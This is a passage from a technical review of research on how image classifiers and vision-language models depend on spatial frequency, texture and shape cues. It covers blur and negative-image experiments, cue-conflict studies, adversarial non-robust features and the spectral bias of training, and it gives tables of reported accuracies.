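Blurring pictures does not always cause a large loss of accuracy. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large network trained on captioned pictures from the web. Blurring the test pictures lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, which matched the human average on the unblurred versions. The filter halves the contrast of waves at about 17 cycles per image, and the pictures have frequencies up to 112 along each axis, so it removed most of the fine detail.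 Many of the pictures were already distorted by noise or other changes, so the six-point loss is hard to compare directly with Jo and Bengio's 18-point loss. The network may also have learned to cope with blur from examples, since the web contains many blurry and enlarged pictures.

### Photographic negatives

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) ran a related experiment that left the spectrum almost unchanged. They replaced every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x, which swaps light and dark but keeps every edge in place.

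| Pictures | Classifier | Correct on originals | Correct on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9-layer network | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Handwritten digits | small network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Traffic signs, colour | 8-layer network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Traffic signs, colour | ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |

Apart from the mean, inverting a picture only flips the sign of each Fourier coefficient. The contrast, the correlations between pixels and the power at every other frequency stay the same. Yet the networks lost far more accuracy on inverted pictures than Jo and Bengio's did on low-pass pictures. Because accuracy can fall this much without any change in the power spectrum, it is harder to attribute the drop in Jo and Bengio's experiment to networks relying on the spectrum in particular.

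Jo and Bengio thought negatives were a worse test than filtering because people find some negatives hard to recognise, as earlier experiments with faces and filtered pictures had shown. They also pointed out that the networks in the negatives experiment were weaker than theirs. Hosseini and colleagues' ten participants lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on negatives of coloured traffic signs and 1.5 on negatives of grey ones, but they had a chart of the possible signs to compare with, and signs have very simple shapes. There are no matching human figures for CIFAR-10.

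Increasing the network's depth from five layers to nine raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives from 38.55% to 47.88% and on the originals from 78.24% to 84.01%. This does not contradict Jo and Bengio's findings, because their smaller network already had 92 layers.

A follow-up, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), showed that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures can have learned very different rules. The researchers trained one design in three ways: on original CIFAR-10 pictures, on originals plus negatives, and on originals plus negatives labelled as the next class in the list. The three networks scored between 75.4% and 79.7% on originals. On negatives, they gave the true class 38.7%, 78.5% and 4.2% of the time.

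### Whether varied training teaches more than the variations

Training on all three sets of pictures nearly closed the gap Jo and Bengio had found, but they doubted that it had taught the network any concepts. They compared it to training on adversarial examples, which protects a network against one kind of attack but may leave it open to others. They thought the network had probably learned a superficial tolerance of the filters, and that another change to the pictures might open a new gap. They did not test the network on a filter it had not seen.

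Geirhos and colleagues' experiments strongly supported them. Networks trained on one distortion did better than people on that distortion, but often failed on others. A network trained on pictures with random black and white dots ("salt-and-pepper" noise) was close to chance on pictures with random grey noise, although the two look alike to people. Training on eight distortions at once did not help with a ninth. Accuracy on the type of noise left out of training was only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

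The strength of the noise mattered. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that the earlier experiments had used far stronger noise. They added milder noise to half of the training pictures and tuned its strength. The network then improved on many distortions it had not trained on, including some that were not noise, and did better than almost all earlier methods on a standard test with corrupted ImageNet pictures.

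Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found similar transfer on CIFAR-10. They held out one corruption at a time, trained on the others, and compared the result with ordinary training. Accuracy on the held-out corruption rose in twelve of thirteen cases, and for salt-and-pepper noise it rose from 54% to 90%. The set included several kinds of noise and blur, which made the test easier because most held-out corruptions were similar to one used in training. But Geirhos and colleagues' networks had failed even when they were trained on a similar corruption.

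Yin and colleagues also found limits to this transfer. Training with random noise lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 90% to 72%. When they trained instead on noise made to have the same average strength at each frequency as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Matching the Fourier statistics of a distortion was evidently not enough to prepare a network for it.

Negatives provide a clearer example of transfer. When Hosseini and colleagues added negatives of nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the training pictures, accuracy on negatives of the tenth rose from 38.7% to 75.8%. The network must therefore have learned something general about inverted brightness. This worked only with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread; accuracy was 15.6% without it.

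Jo and Bengio were therefore too pessimistic if they meant that a network learns to tolerate only the exact changes it has seen. Their more cautious claim still holds, because tolerating many kinds of noise, or inverted brightness, does not show that a network has learned what a dog is.

### Useful cues that people cannot see

The best evidence for the shared-cue account came two years later, from experiments that made such cues the only useful information in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, randomly picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture. They changed the pixels almost invisibly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the results looked like normal pictures with random labels.

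A new network trained on this collection classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. In a second version, the new class depended only on the original class, so all pictures of one class received the same wrong label. Although this consistently paired the visible objects with wrong labels, a network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7% on the same test. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their class.

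Some of the 63.3% may come from visible features that leaked into the altered pictures, though Goh found in a separate analysis that such leakage could account for only a small amount of accuracy. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because any visible features would mislead the network. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, since Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful patterns.

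These experiments confirm that networks can learn predictive cues that people don't notice, as Jo and Bengio had proposed, but they don't show that the cues are Fourier statistics. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial changes to images shown to an ordinary network were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. The changes stand out most at high frequencies because photographs have so little power there, which had encouraged the belief that they are mainly a high-frequency problem. Removing high frequencies, for example by JPEG compression, does not protect a network from adversarial changes at lower ones.

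More recent experiments also suggest that frequency is only a small part of the explanation. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks made harder to fool by training that pushed their internal signals to resemble activity in the human visual cortex. The more these networks relied on frequencies between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the more robust they were (rank correlation 0.98). But when the researchers trained other networks to rely on this band, by scrambling the phases of all waves outside it in some training pictures, the networks became easier to fool. Steering networks towards low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it changed their use of frequencies much more than the brain-based training had.

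## 2018 to 2026: texture, shape and frequency bands as competing cues

Jo and Bengio's filters altered every class in the same way, so their experiment could not show which cues a network uses to tell classes apart. A cue-conflict experiment tests this more directly by combining one property of a cat, for example, with another property of an elephant in a single picture, and recording which animal a network or a person names. In 2018 one such experiment suggested that networks rely mainly on texture and people mainly on shape. Researchers have since run similar experiments with conflicting frequency bands, and found that which cue determines the answer depends heavily on how strongly the picture presents each one.

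### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared two accounts of how networks recognise objects. The usual account is that a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The other is that small patches of surface, such as fur or feathers, are enough for a network to recognise an object.

They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of sixteen categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. They kept only pictures that four well-known networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and the four networks assigned each picture to a category. The people's instructions did not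 mention shape or texture.

| Observer | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape's class for 11.7% of the pictures, the texture's class for 48.4%, and some other class for the remaining 40%. Its "shape bias" of 19.5% counts only the first two groups, 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4).

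Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had not been trained on drawings, so their errors could have come from unfamiliarity. The conflict pictures are less open to this objection because a network that fails completely on them gives an answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture.

### Changing the training pictures

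Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use shape rather than texture by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object keeps its outline, but its texture no longer helps predict its class. A ResNet-50 trained on it followed shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict pictures, compared with 22% for one trained on the original ImageNet. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, so the network could not have succeeded by learning the quirks of one method.

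To check that the repainting had removed the local cues, they tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network included the right class in its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When they trained and tested it on stylised pictures, the figure was 10%, compared with 79% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

The network trained on stylised pictures also coped better with the kind of picture it had not been trained on. It scored 82.6% on ordinary pictures by the same top-five measure, while the network trained on ordinary pictures scored 16.4% on stylised ones. As with Jo and Bengio's low-pass training, a network can learn a rule that works reasonably well on both kinds of picture, but ordinary training does not produce one. The rule it does produce is more accurate on ordinary pictures, where the standard network's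 first guess was right 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the stylised network.

Hermann and colleagues then asked how much of the networks' texture preference came from their design. They trained networks on conflict pictures, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One set of pictures used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design did not prevent them from learning shape.

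The usual way of preparing training pictures mattered more. Standard training uses random crops that cover 8% to 100% of a picture. A small crop of a dog contains plenty of fur but no outline. Cropping at the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues also made random changes to the training pictures' appearance, and the effects on shape bias added up.

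| Training, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last four steps lowered accuracy, which suggests that texture is partly a legitimate cue in ImageNet. The dataset includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, and a classifier needs the texture of their coats to tell them apart.

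Architecture had a smaller effect. A network that replaced convolution with attention, the operation transformers rely on, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network. SimCLR, a method of learning without labels, reached 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels reached 40.4% when it used the same changes to the pictures.

Networks that classified pictures by texture still contained information about shape. When pictures combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, a linear probe on ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the shape 66% of the time and the texture 81% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The preference for texture therefore comes partly from how the final layers use that information.

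### Texture, the power spectrum and fine detail

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a wall of bottles is a texture but a single bottle is not. Texture depends on many more statistics than the power spectrum contains. For example, scrambling the phases in a photograph of elephant skin keeps its power spectrum but destroys the wrinkles.

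Style transfer uses a richer description, which measures how strongly the outputs of a trained network's filters vary together, averaged over all positions in the picture. Because the network is non-linear, these averages include higher-order statistics. Gatys and colleagues had found that a linear classifier given only such averages was almost as accurate as the full network. So a network can have a texture bias without using the power spectrum as such, and the conflict experiment does not test Jo and Bengio's claim about Fourier statistics.

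Texture also differs from fine detail. The repeating pattern in a wall of bottles can be coarse, while a plain black silhouette has no surface texture but has power at high frequencies because its outline is sharp. A low-pass filter blurs that outline but preserves the coarse texture. This helps to explain why the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet coped better than the ordinary one with almost every distortion, including noise and reduced contrast, but worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain extra high-frequency detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network can evidently learn to use shape without learning to use low frequencies.

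### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the conflict experiment. The "texture" in its pictures also included colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread this texture over the background as well as the object, which favours networks that add up evidence from across the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

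Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting cues against each other. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. A bilateral filter smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures into sixteen categories. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

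| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothed surfaces | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on captioned pictures | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The drop in accuracy on shuffled 6-by-6 grids is strong evidence that ResNet-50 does more than count small patches of surface. Each piece stays intact and is about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling should barely affect a network that only counts such patches. Shuffling 3-by-3 grids, whose pieces are about 75 pixels wide, preserved most of ResNet-50's accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 therefore seems to need structures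 between about 37 and 75 pixels wide, although the artificial edges between shuffled pieces may account for some of the loss.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have reduced the network's accuracy by far more than a fifth. But it would also have damaged the edges, as a stronger blur did in the same tests.

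Some of the disagreement with the 2018 experiment is about terminology. Its definition of texture allowed for small shapes inside a repeating pattern, some of which would count as local shape under the 2025 definition. In both experiments, standard networks depended much less on an object's overall outline than on smaller pieces. In the newer experiment, people also kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, so people do not need the whole outline either, even though they follow it when it conflicts with texture.

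The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of picture. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other collections, networks for aerial photographs lost the most accuracy from smoothing, and those for medical images lost the most from greyscale. Neither preference is necessarily a fault, since fields and residential areas differ mostly in surface pattern, and stains and skin lesions differ in colour.

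### Maps of sensitivity to single waves

Yin and colleagues developed a finer frequency test than Jo and Bengio's filters. They added a single wave to each test picture, always at the same strength, and recorded how often the network misclassified the pictures. They repeated this for every frequency and orientation and plotted the error rates on the frequency plane as a "Fourier heat map". On CIFAR-10, the wave typically changed a pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range.

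An ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random noise or adversarial examples made networks far more tolerant of high-frequency waves but slightly less tolerant of the lowest-frequency ones. When strong noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

The same trade-off appeared with more realistic distortions. Relative to the spectrum of a photograph, noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low ones. The table shows the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, including two that were trained and tested with a fixed filter applied to their input.

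| Network | Originals | Random noise | Frosted-glass blur | Reduced contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 45% | 42% | 44% | 57% |
| Trained with noise | 74% | 70% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Behind a low-pass filter | 71% | 49% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Behind a high-pass filter | 75% | 40% | 35% | 49% | 65% |
| AutoAugment | 77% | 58% | 51% | 57% | 65% |

The two filtered networks are the clearest evidence that frequency causes the trade-off, because the filters were the only change to the design. But AutoAugment avoided the trade-off, improving the results in every column. It is a varied mixture of image changes that an earlier search had selected for accuracy on ordinary pictures.

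A heat map does not necessarily show which frequencies a network uses. The added wave has the same strength at every frequency, so it is small compared with a photograph's own waves at low frequencies and very large compared with them at high ones. Photographs vary a lot at low frequencies and almost not at all at high ones, so a network trained on them could produce this map without getting any useful information from fine detail.

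### Detail that people barely see

Other experiments tested directly whether fine detail contains information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was above 30% with a low-pass filter that left little more than blobs of colour, and about 50% with a high-pass filter that left the pictures looking almost blank until the researchers boosted the contrast.

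Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 pictures. They split each test picture into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 in the Fourier spectrum. They show eight examples in which the network misclassifies the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original, but correctly classifies the high-frequency part, which is barely visible.

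Those examples show that a network can depend on fine detail for a particular picture, but not how often it does. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on unfiltered pictures.

| Radius of the split | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
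| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so a network that had learned only from fine detail was mostly useless on whole pictures. The 50% on ImageNet is consistent with this, because those test pictures had gone through the same filter as the training pictures. In the CIFAR-10 test, the pictures also contained low frequencies, which hold most of a picture's variance and which the network had never learned to ignore. Fine detail contains a good deal of information about the class, but a rule based on it alone fails when the other frequencies are restored.

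Wang and colleagues also used these results to explain why accuracy and robustness can conflict. If a network classifies a picture correctly but changes its answer when the high frequencies are removed, it cannot be robust to every change of that size. This is true by definition, but the change is large. If pixels have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, removing all frequencies beyond a radius of 12 typically alters them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial changes in the same paper alter no pixel by more than about 0.03, so this argument does not explain them.

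Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelled pictures showed that networks can learn from nearly invisible changes, use the term "non-robust features" for patterns that predict the class well in the data but that a small, deliberate change can destroy or reverse. The earlier example of two classes whose power differs twofold in one band shows how a pattern can be both predictive and fragile. As long as pictures of the same class vary little, this difference can identify the class almost perfectly, even in a high-frequency band that holds only 1% of the picture's variance. An attacker can erase the difference by shrinking the waves in the band to 71% of their size, which halves their power. This changes the picture by about 3% of its contrast, or fewer than 2 of the 256 levels in a picture with a standard deviation of 60 levels.

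Nobody has shown that the non-robust features in real photographs are mainly of this kind, and the even spread of adversarial changes over frequencies suggests that many are not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial pictures that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

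### Which frequencies matter most

By 2020 many researchers described networks as biased towards high frequencies. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier experiments had set the boundary between "high" and "low" more or less by eye. They instead divided the spectrum into bands with equal energy, five for small pictures and ten for larger ones, then removed one band at a time and measured the loss of accuracy.

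The importance of each frequency band varied greatly between datasets. Of the five bands, the third and fourth mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the second and third mattered most on SVHN's house numbers. The lower bands generally mattered more on larger images of animals and faces. Three families of networks produced similarly shaped curves, and depth made little difference, so the pattern seems to come mainly from the images.

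Removing a low band usually changes the pixels more than removing a higher one, even when the bands have the same average energy. When Abello and colleagues divided the loss of accuracy by the size of the change, the ratio was highest for the middle and upper bands in every collection. They suggest "mid-frequency bias" as a better name. Even that name can mislead, because a band can matter for good reasons. For example, removing the second or third band from a house number blurs its edges enough to confuse people too.

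Equal energy is also only one way to make bands comparable. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture with a 1/f² spectrum, the highest-frequency fifth of the energy is spread over roughly three quarters of the waves, so bands with equal numbers of waves would divide the spectrum quite differently and could give a different ranking.

*Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) concludes that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, which is nearly the opposite of the high-frequency account. It attributes this partly to how consistent each band is within a class. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists several methods then in use, including adding waves, removing bands, testing on a single band, and measuring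 how much an image must change in one frequency direction before the network's answer changes. A network may get most of its correct answers from low frequencies even if changes to high frequencies alter its answers most easily.

### Frequency information in newer networks

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained on class labels. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) examined vision transformers trained in other ways: two versions of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions. They calculated the share of each picture's power in each of twelve frequency bands, then fitted linear probes to predict those shares from each network's internal features at four depths. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual shares in new pictures.

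| Network | First layer | Middle | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

These figures are averages over the twelve frequency bands for ImageNet pictures, and a second collection showed the same pattern. Information about the power spectrum was easiest to read out in the middle of each network. CLIP's final step, which converts visual features into a form comparable with text, lost no more of this information than a random projection of the same size would. DINOv2 lost more at its output, especially at low and middle frequencies.

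The rise from the first layer to the middle is hard to interpret. First-layer features are weighted sums of pixels, and Kitessa and Zhao averaged them over the whole picture. Light and dark stripes cancel in such an average, so it can hold very little information about the power of fine waves, whatever the individual features contain. The fall from the middle to the output is more informative, but it shows only what a linear probe can recover. The networks may contain the spectral information without using it, because the study did not test whether changing that information affected their behaviour.

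### How the cutoff decides the winner

The most recent conflict experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) combined the low frequencies of one object's photograph with the high frequencies of another's. The standard cutoff between the two bands was 15% of the highest frequency along each axis. Models from three families and a large group of people online chose the best description of each image from a list of objects. People chose the object that supplied the low frequencies in 79.5% of their answers, and no model did so in more than 61%. Gemma models chose the high-frequency object more often, while InternVL and most Qwen models chose the low-frequency one more often.

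These differences almost disappeared at other cutoffs. The table shows the range for four models and an estimate of how much of the combined picture's variance comes from the low-frequency photograph. The estimate assumes that both photographs have the same contrast and a 1/f² spectrum.

| Cutoff, as a share of the highest frequency | Variance from the low-frequency photograph | Answers that followed low frequencies |
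|---|---|---|
| 5% | about half | at most 1.3% |
| 15% | about two thirds | 42% to 60% |
| 30% | about four fifths | 93% to 96% |
| 50% | nearly nine tenths | at least 99.9% |

Testing only the 5% cutoff would suggest that every model is overwhelmingly biased towards high frequencies, while testing only 50% would suggest the reverse. Giving the two photographs equal variance does not make the test neutral either. Their variance is about equal at 5%, where the models almost always classify the image by its high frequencies, probably because a few coarse waves are not enough to identify an object.

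The same problem affects any cue-conflict experiment. Suppose an observer gives weights w₁ and w₂ to two cues with strengths s₁ and s₂, and follows the first cue whenever w₁s₁ > w₂s₂. The observer's choice shows which product is larger, but the experimenter sets the strengths. Making one cue strong enough will produce a "bias" towards it in any observer that gives it some weight. In the 2018 experiment, style transfer set the strengths of shape and texture, and covering the background with texture strengthened the texture cue. ResNet-50's 22% therefore depends on both the network and those pictures. The gap between the network and people is more meaningful because both saw the same pictures. Varying a cue's strength until each observer is evenly split would measure that gap better than a single percentage.

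The same cue in a picture can be stronger for one observer than for another. A hybrid picture looks like its high-frequency object from close up and its low-frequency object from far away. Gavrikov and colleagues' participants looked at the pictures on mobile devices, which probably increased their preference for low frequencies. For the models, the number of tokens, the units into which they divide a picture, plays a role similar to viewing distance. The researchers reduced the maximum for one Gemma model from 1,120 tokens to 70, so that each token covered a larger area, without changing the model's weights. Its low-frequency answers rose from 42.1% to 80.5%, which matched the human figure.

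Asking a model to attend to a particular frequency band had only a modest effect. With the best wording an automated search found, four models followed the low frequencies in 57% to 68% of answers when asked to, and the high frequencies in 48% to 67%. The researchers then trained a small set of extra inputs for two of the models, leaving the models unchanged. With these inputs, 87% to 99% of answers followed the chosen band, so these two models could use either band even though written instructions gave little control over which one they used.

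Gavrikov and colleagues also repeated the old experiment of combining the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another. People named the object from the image that supplied the phases in 97.4% of their answers, and every model did so in at least 98.7%. When the researchers asked four models for captions instead, none mentioned the object from the image that supplied the amplitudes. This test favours phase, so it leaves open whether a model uses small spectral differences to choose between classes when its other evidence makes them almost equally likely.

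## 2019 to 2026: why training finds simple statistics first

A network that could recognise objects by their shape often relies on something simpler, such as texture. One reason is that training changes the weights in small steps, and some patterns lower the error in far fewer steps than others. In photographs, the patterns learned fastest tend to be the average colour and brightness of each part of the picture, followed by correlations between pairs of pixels. Patterns that involve many pixels at once, such as outlines, usually take longer.

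### How input variance sets the speed of learning

The effect appears even in a linear model with two inputs. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and average zero, with variances v₁ = 100 and v₂ = 1. The correct output is w₁\*x₁ + w₂\*x₂, and the model has to find the two weights. Half its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac12\left[100\,(w_1-w_1^*)^2+(w_2-w_2^*)^2\right]$$

Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of this error times a learning rate μ. The slope for weight j is v_j(w_j − w_j\*), so every step multiplies that weight's distance from its target by 1 − μv_j. After t steps,

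$$w_j(t)=(1-\mu v_j)^t\,w_j(0)+\left[1-(1-\mu v_j)^t\right]w_j^*$$

With μ = 0.001, a step removes 10% of the remaining distance for the first weight and 0.1% for the second.

| Steps | Distance covered, variance 100 | Distance covered, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 22 | 90% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 2,302 | practically all | 90% |

A higher learning rate speeds up both weights but does not remove the gap between them. At μ = 0.01 the first weight reaches its target in one step, while the second still needs 230 steps to cover 90% of the distance. Above μ = 0.02 the first weight overshoots its target by more at each step and never settles.

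Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that nearly the same formula describes deep linear networks early in training if their layers are wide enough. The directions are then the principal components of the pictures, which are independent patterns of variation ranked by variance. For photographs, these are roughly waves if the statistics don't depend on position, and the strongest waves have low frequencies. With a 1/f² power spectrum, a wave with one cycle per image has 100 times the power of a wave with ten, so these could be the two inputs in the example. Learning time grows as f², so a wave with 16 cycles takes about 256 times as long to learn as a wave with one.

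Variance determines only how fast a weight reaches its target, because the target depends on the labels. If a strong wave is unrelated to the class, its target weight is zero, and gradient descent reaches it quickly.

A linear model of the pixels also can't use the power spectrum itself. If a wave has random phase in both classes, its average contribution to the score is zero in both, even if its power differs between them. The spectrum-based classifiers of around 2000 avoided this problem because they received the power as input. Early in training, a linear model finds a difference between the average pictures of two classes, such as a brighter upper half.

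The 2019 paper *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* found that real networks, although nonlinear, begin by learning something close to a linear classifier. It left open why. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of pictures at each step.)

Hacohen and Weinshall also tested their theory on non-linear convolutional networks. They trained 100 of them on photographs of five kinds of small mammal and, during training, tested them on pictures reduced to their strongest principal components. Accuracy on pictures with only one or ten components peaked after a few passes through the training set and then fell, while accuracy on those with 100 or 1,000 kept rising for longer. The non-linear networks also learned individual pictures in a similar order to linear ones, with a correlation of 0.85.

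Hacohen and Weinshall whitened the pictures to remove the effect of variance, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. Linear networks then learned every direction at the same speed. Non-linear networks learned pictures in a less consistent order, but some consistency remained, so variance can't be the only influence on the order.

Convolution adds a further preference, for the frequencies that most strongly separate the classes. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) analyses a linear network that slides one large filter over the picture. Early in training, the power of each wave in the filter grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to that wave's strength in the pattern that separates the classes. If one wave is twice as strong as another, it can grow 10,000-fold while the other grows only 100-fold. By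 then the network may have fitted the pattern, which stops the growth and leaves only a few dominant frequencies in the final filter.

The dominant frequencies can be high or low, but in photographs they are usually low, because fine details fall in different places in different pictures and mostly cancel in a class average. Pinson and colleagues suggest that the preference for dominant frequencies might help explain networks' reliance on texture, but they did not test this. Their deep non-linear network reached a lower error than a linear one even though both had learned the same class averages, so it must have learned something else.

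### The frequency of a picture and the frequency of a function

Many papers that say networks learn "low frequencies first" are referring to the frequency of the function that a trained network computes, not the spatial frequencies in an image. A function's frequency describes how rapidly the score changes as the input changes. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function first, and called this "spectral bias".

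A six-layer network was trained to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The input was a single number, not an image, so these were not spatial frequencies. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This differs from the linear example, where the strongest input direction was learned first.

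A classifier can rely on high-frequency detail in an image and still compute a low-frequency function, or the reverse. In the earlier row of four pixels, multiplying the values by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adding the results measured the fastest wave. A classifier that used this sum as its score would depend entirely on the finest detail, but its function would be as smooth as possible because the score changes along a straight line as that wave gets stronger. A classifier that switched its answer whenever average brightness rose by one grey level would ignore all detail, but its function would have a very high frequency.

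*Frequency Principle* (2019) makes this distinction explicitly, calling one "image frequency" and the other "response frequency". *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, a 2021 paper on networks that generate pictures, also distinguishes them but applies the name "spectral bias" to both. Hacohen and Weinshall also point out that the effect of input variance would be the same whatever the labels were, whereas spectral bias depends on the function that the labels require.

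The two effects may still reinforce each other in photographs. Suppose two classes differ by one standard deviation along each direction in the linear example. They are then 10 apart along the strong direction but only 1 apart along the weak one, so a classifier that relies on the weak direction must change its output over a tenth of the distance. The output runs from 0 to 1, and a sharper change between these limits requires higher function frequencies. Separating classes by fine detail may therefore require a function that networks are slow to learn.

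In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and this bias was sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to give the function the network learned higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the images of each class.

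The shape of the data also affects how easily networks learn a pattern. When Rahaman and colleagues bent their line of inputs into a flower-shaped curve, networks learned high-frequency waves along it more easily as the number of petals increased. They explain that a function can vary slowly across the surrounding space and still vary rapidly along a winding curve. The order in which a network learns patterns therefore can't be predicted from image frequencies alone.

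### Training on pictures without objects

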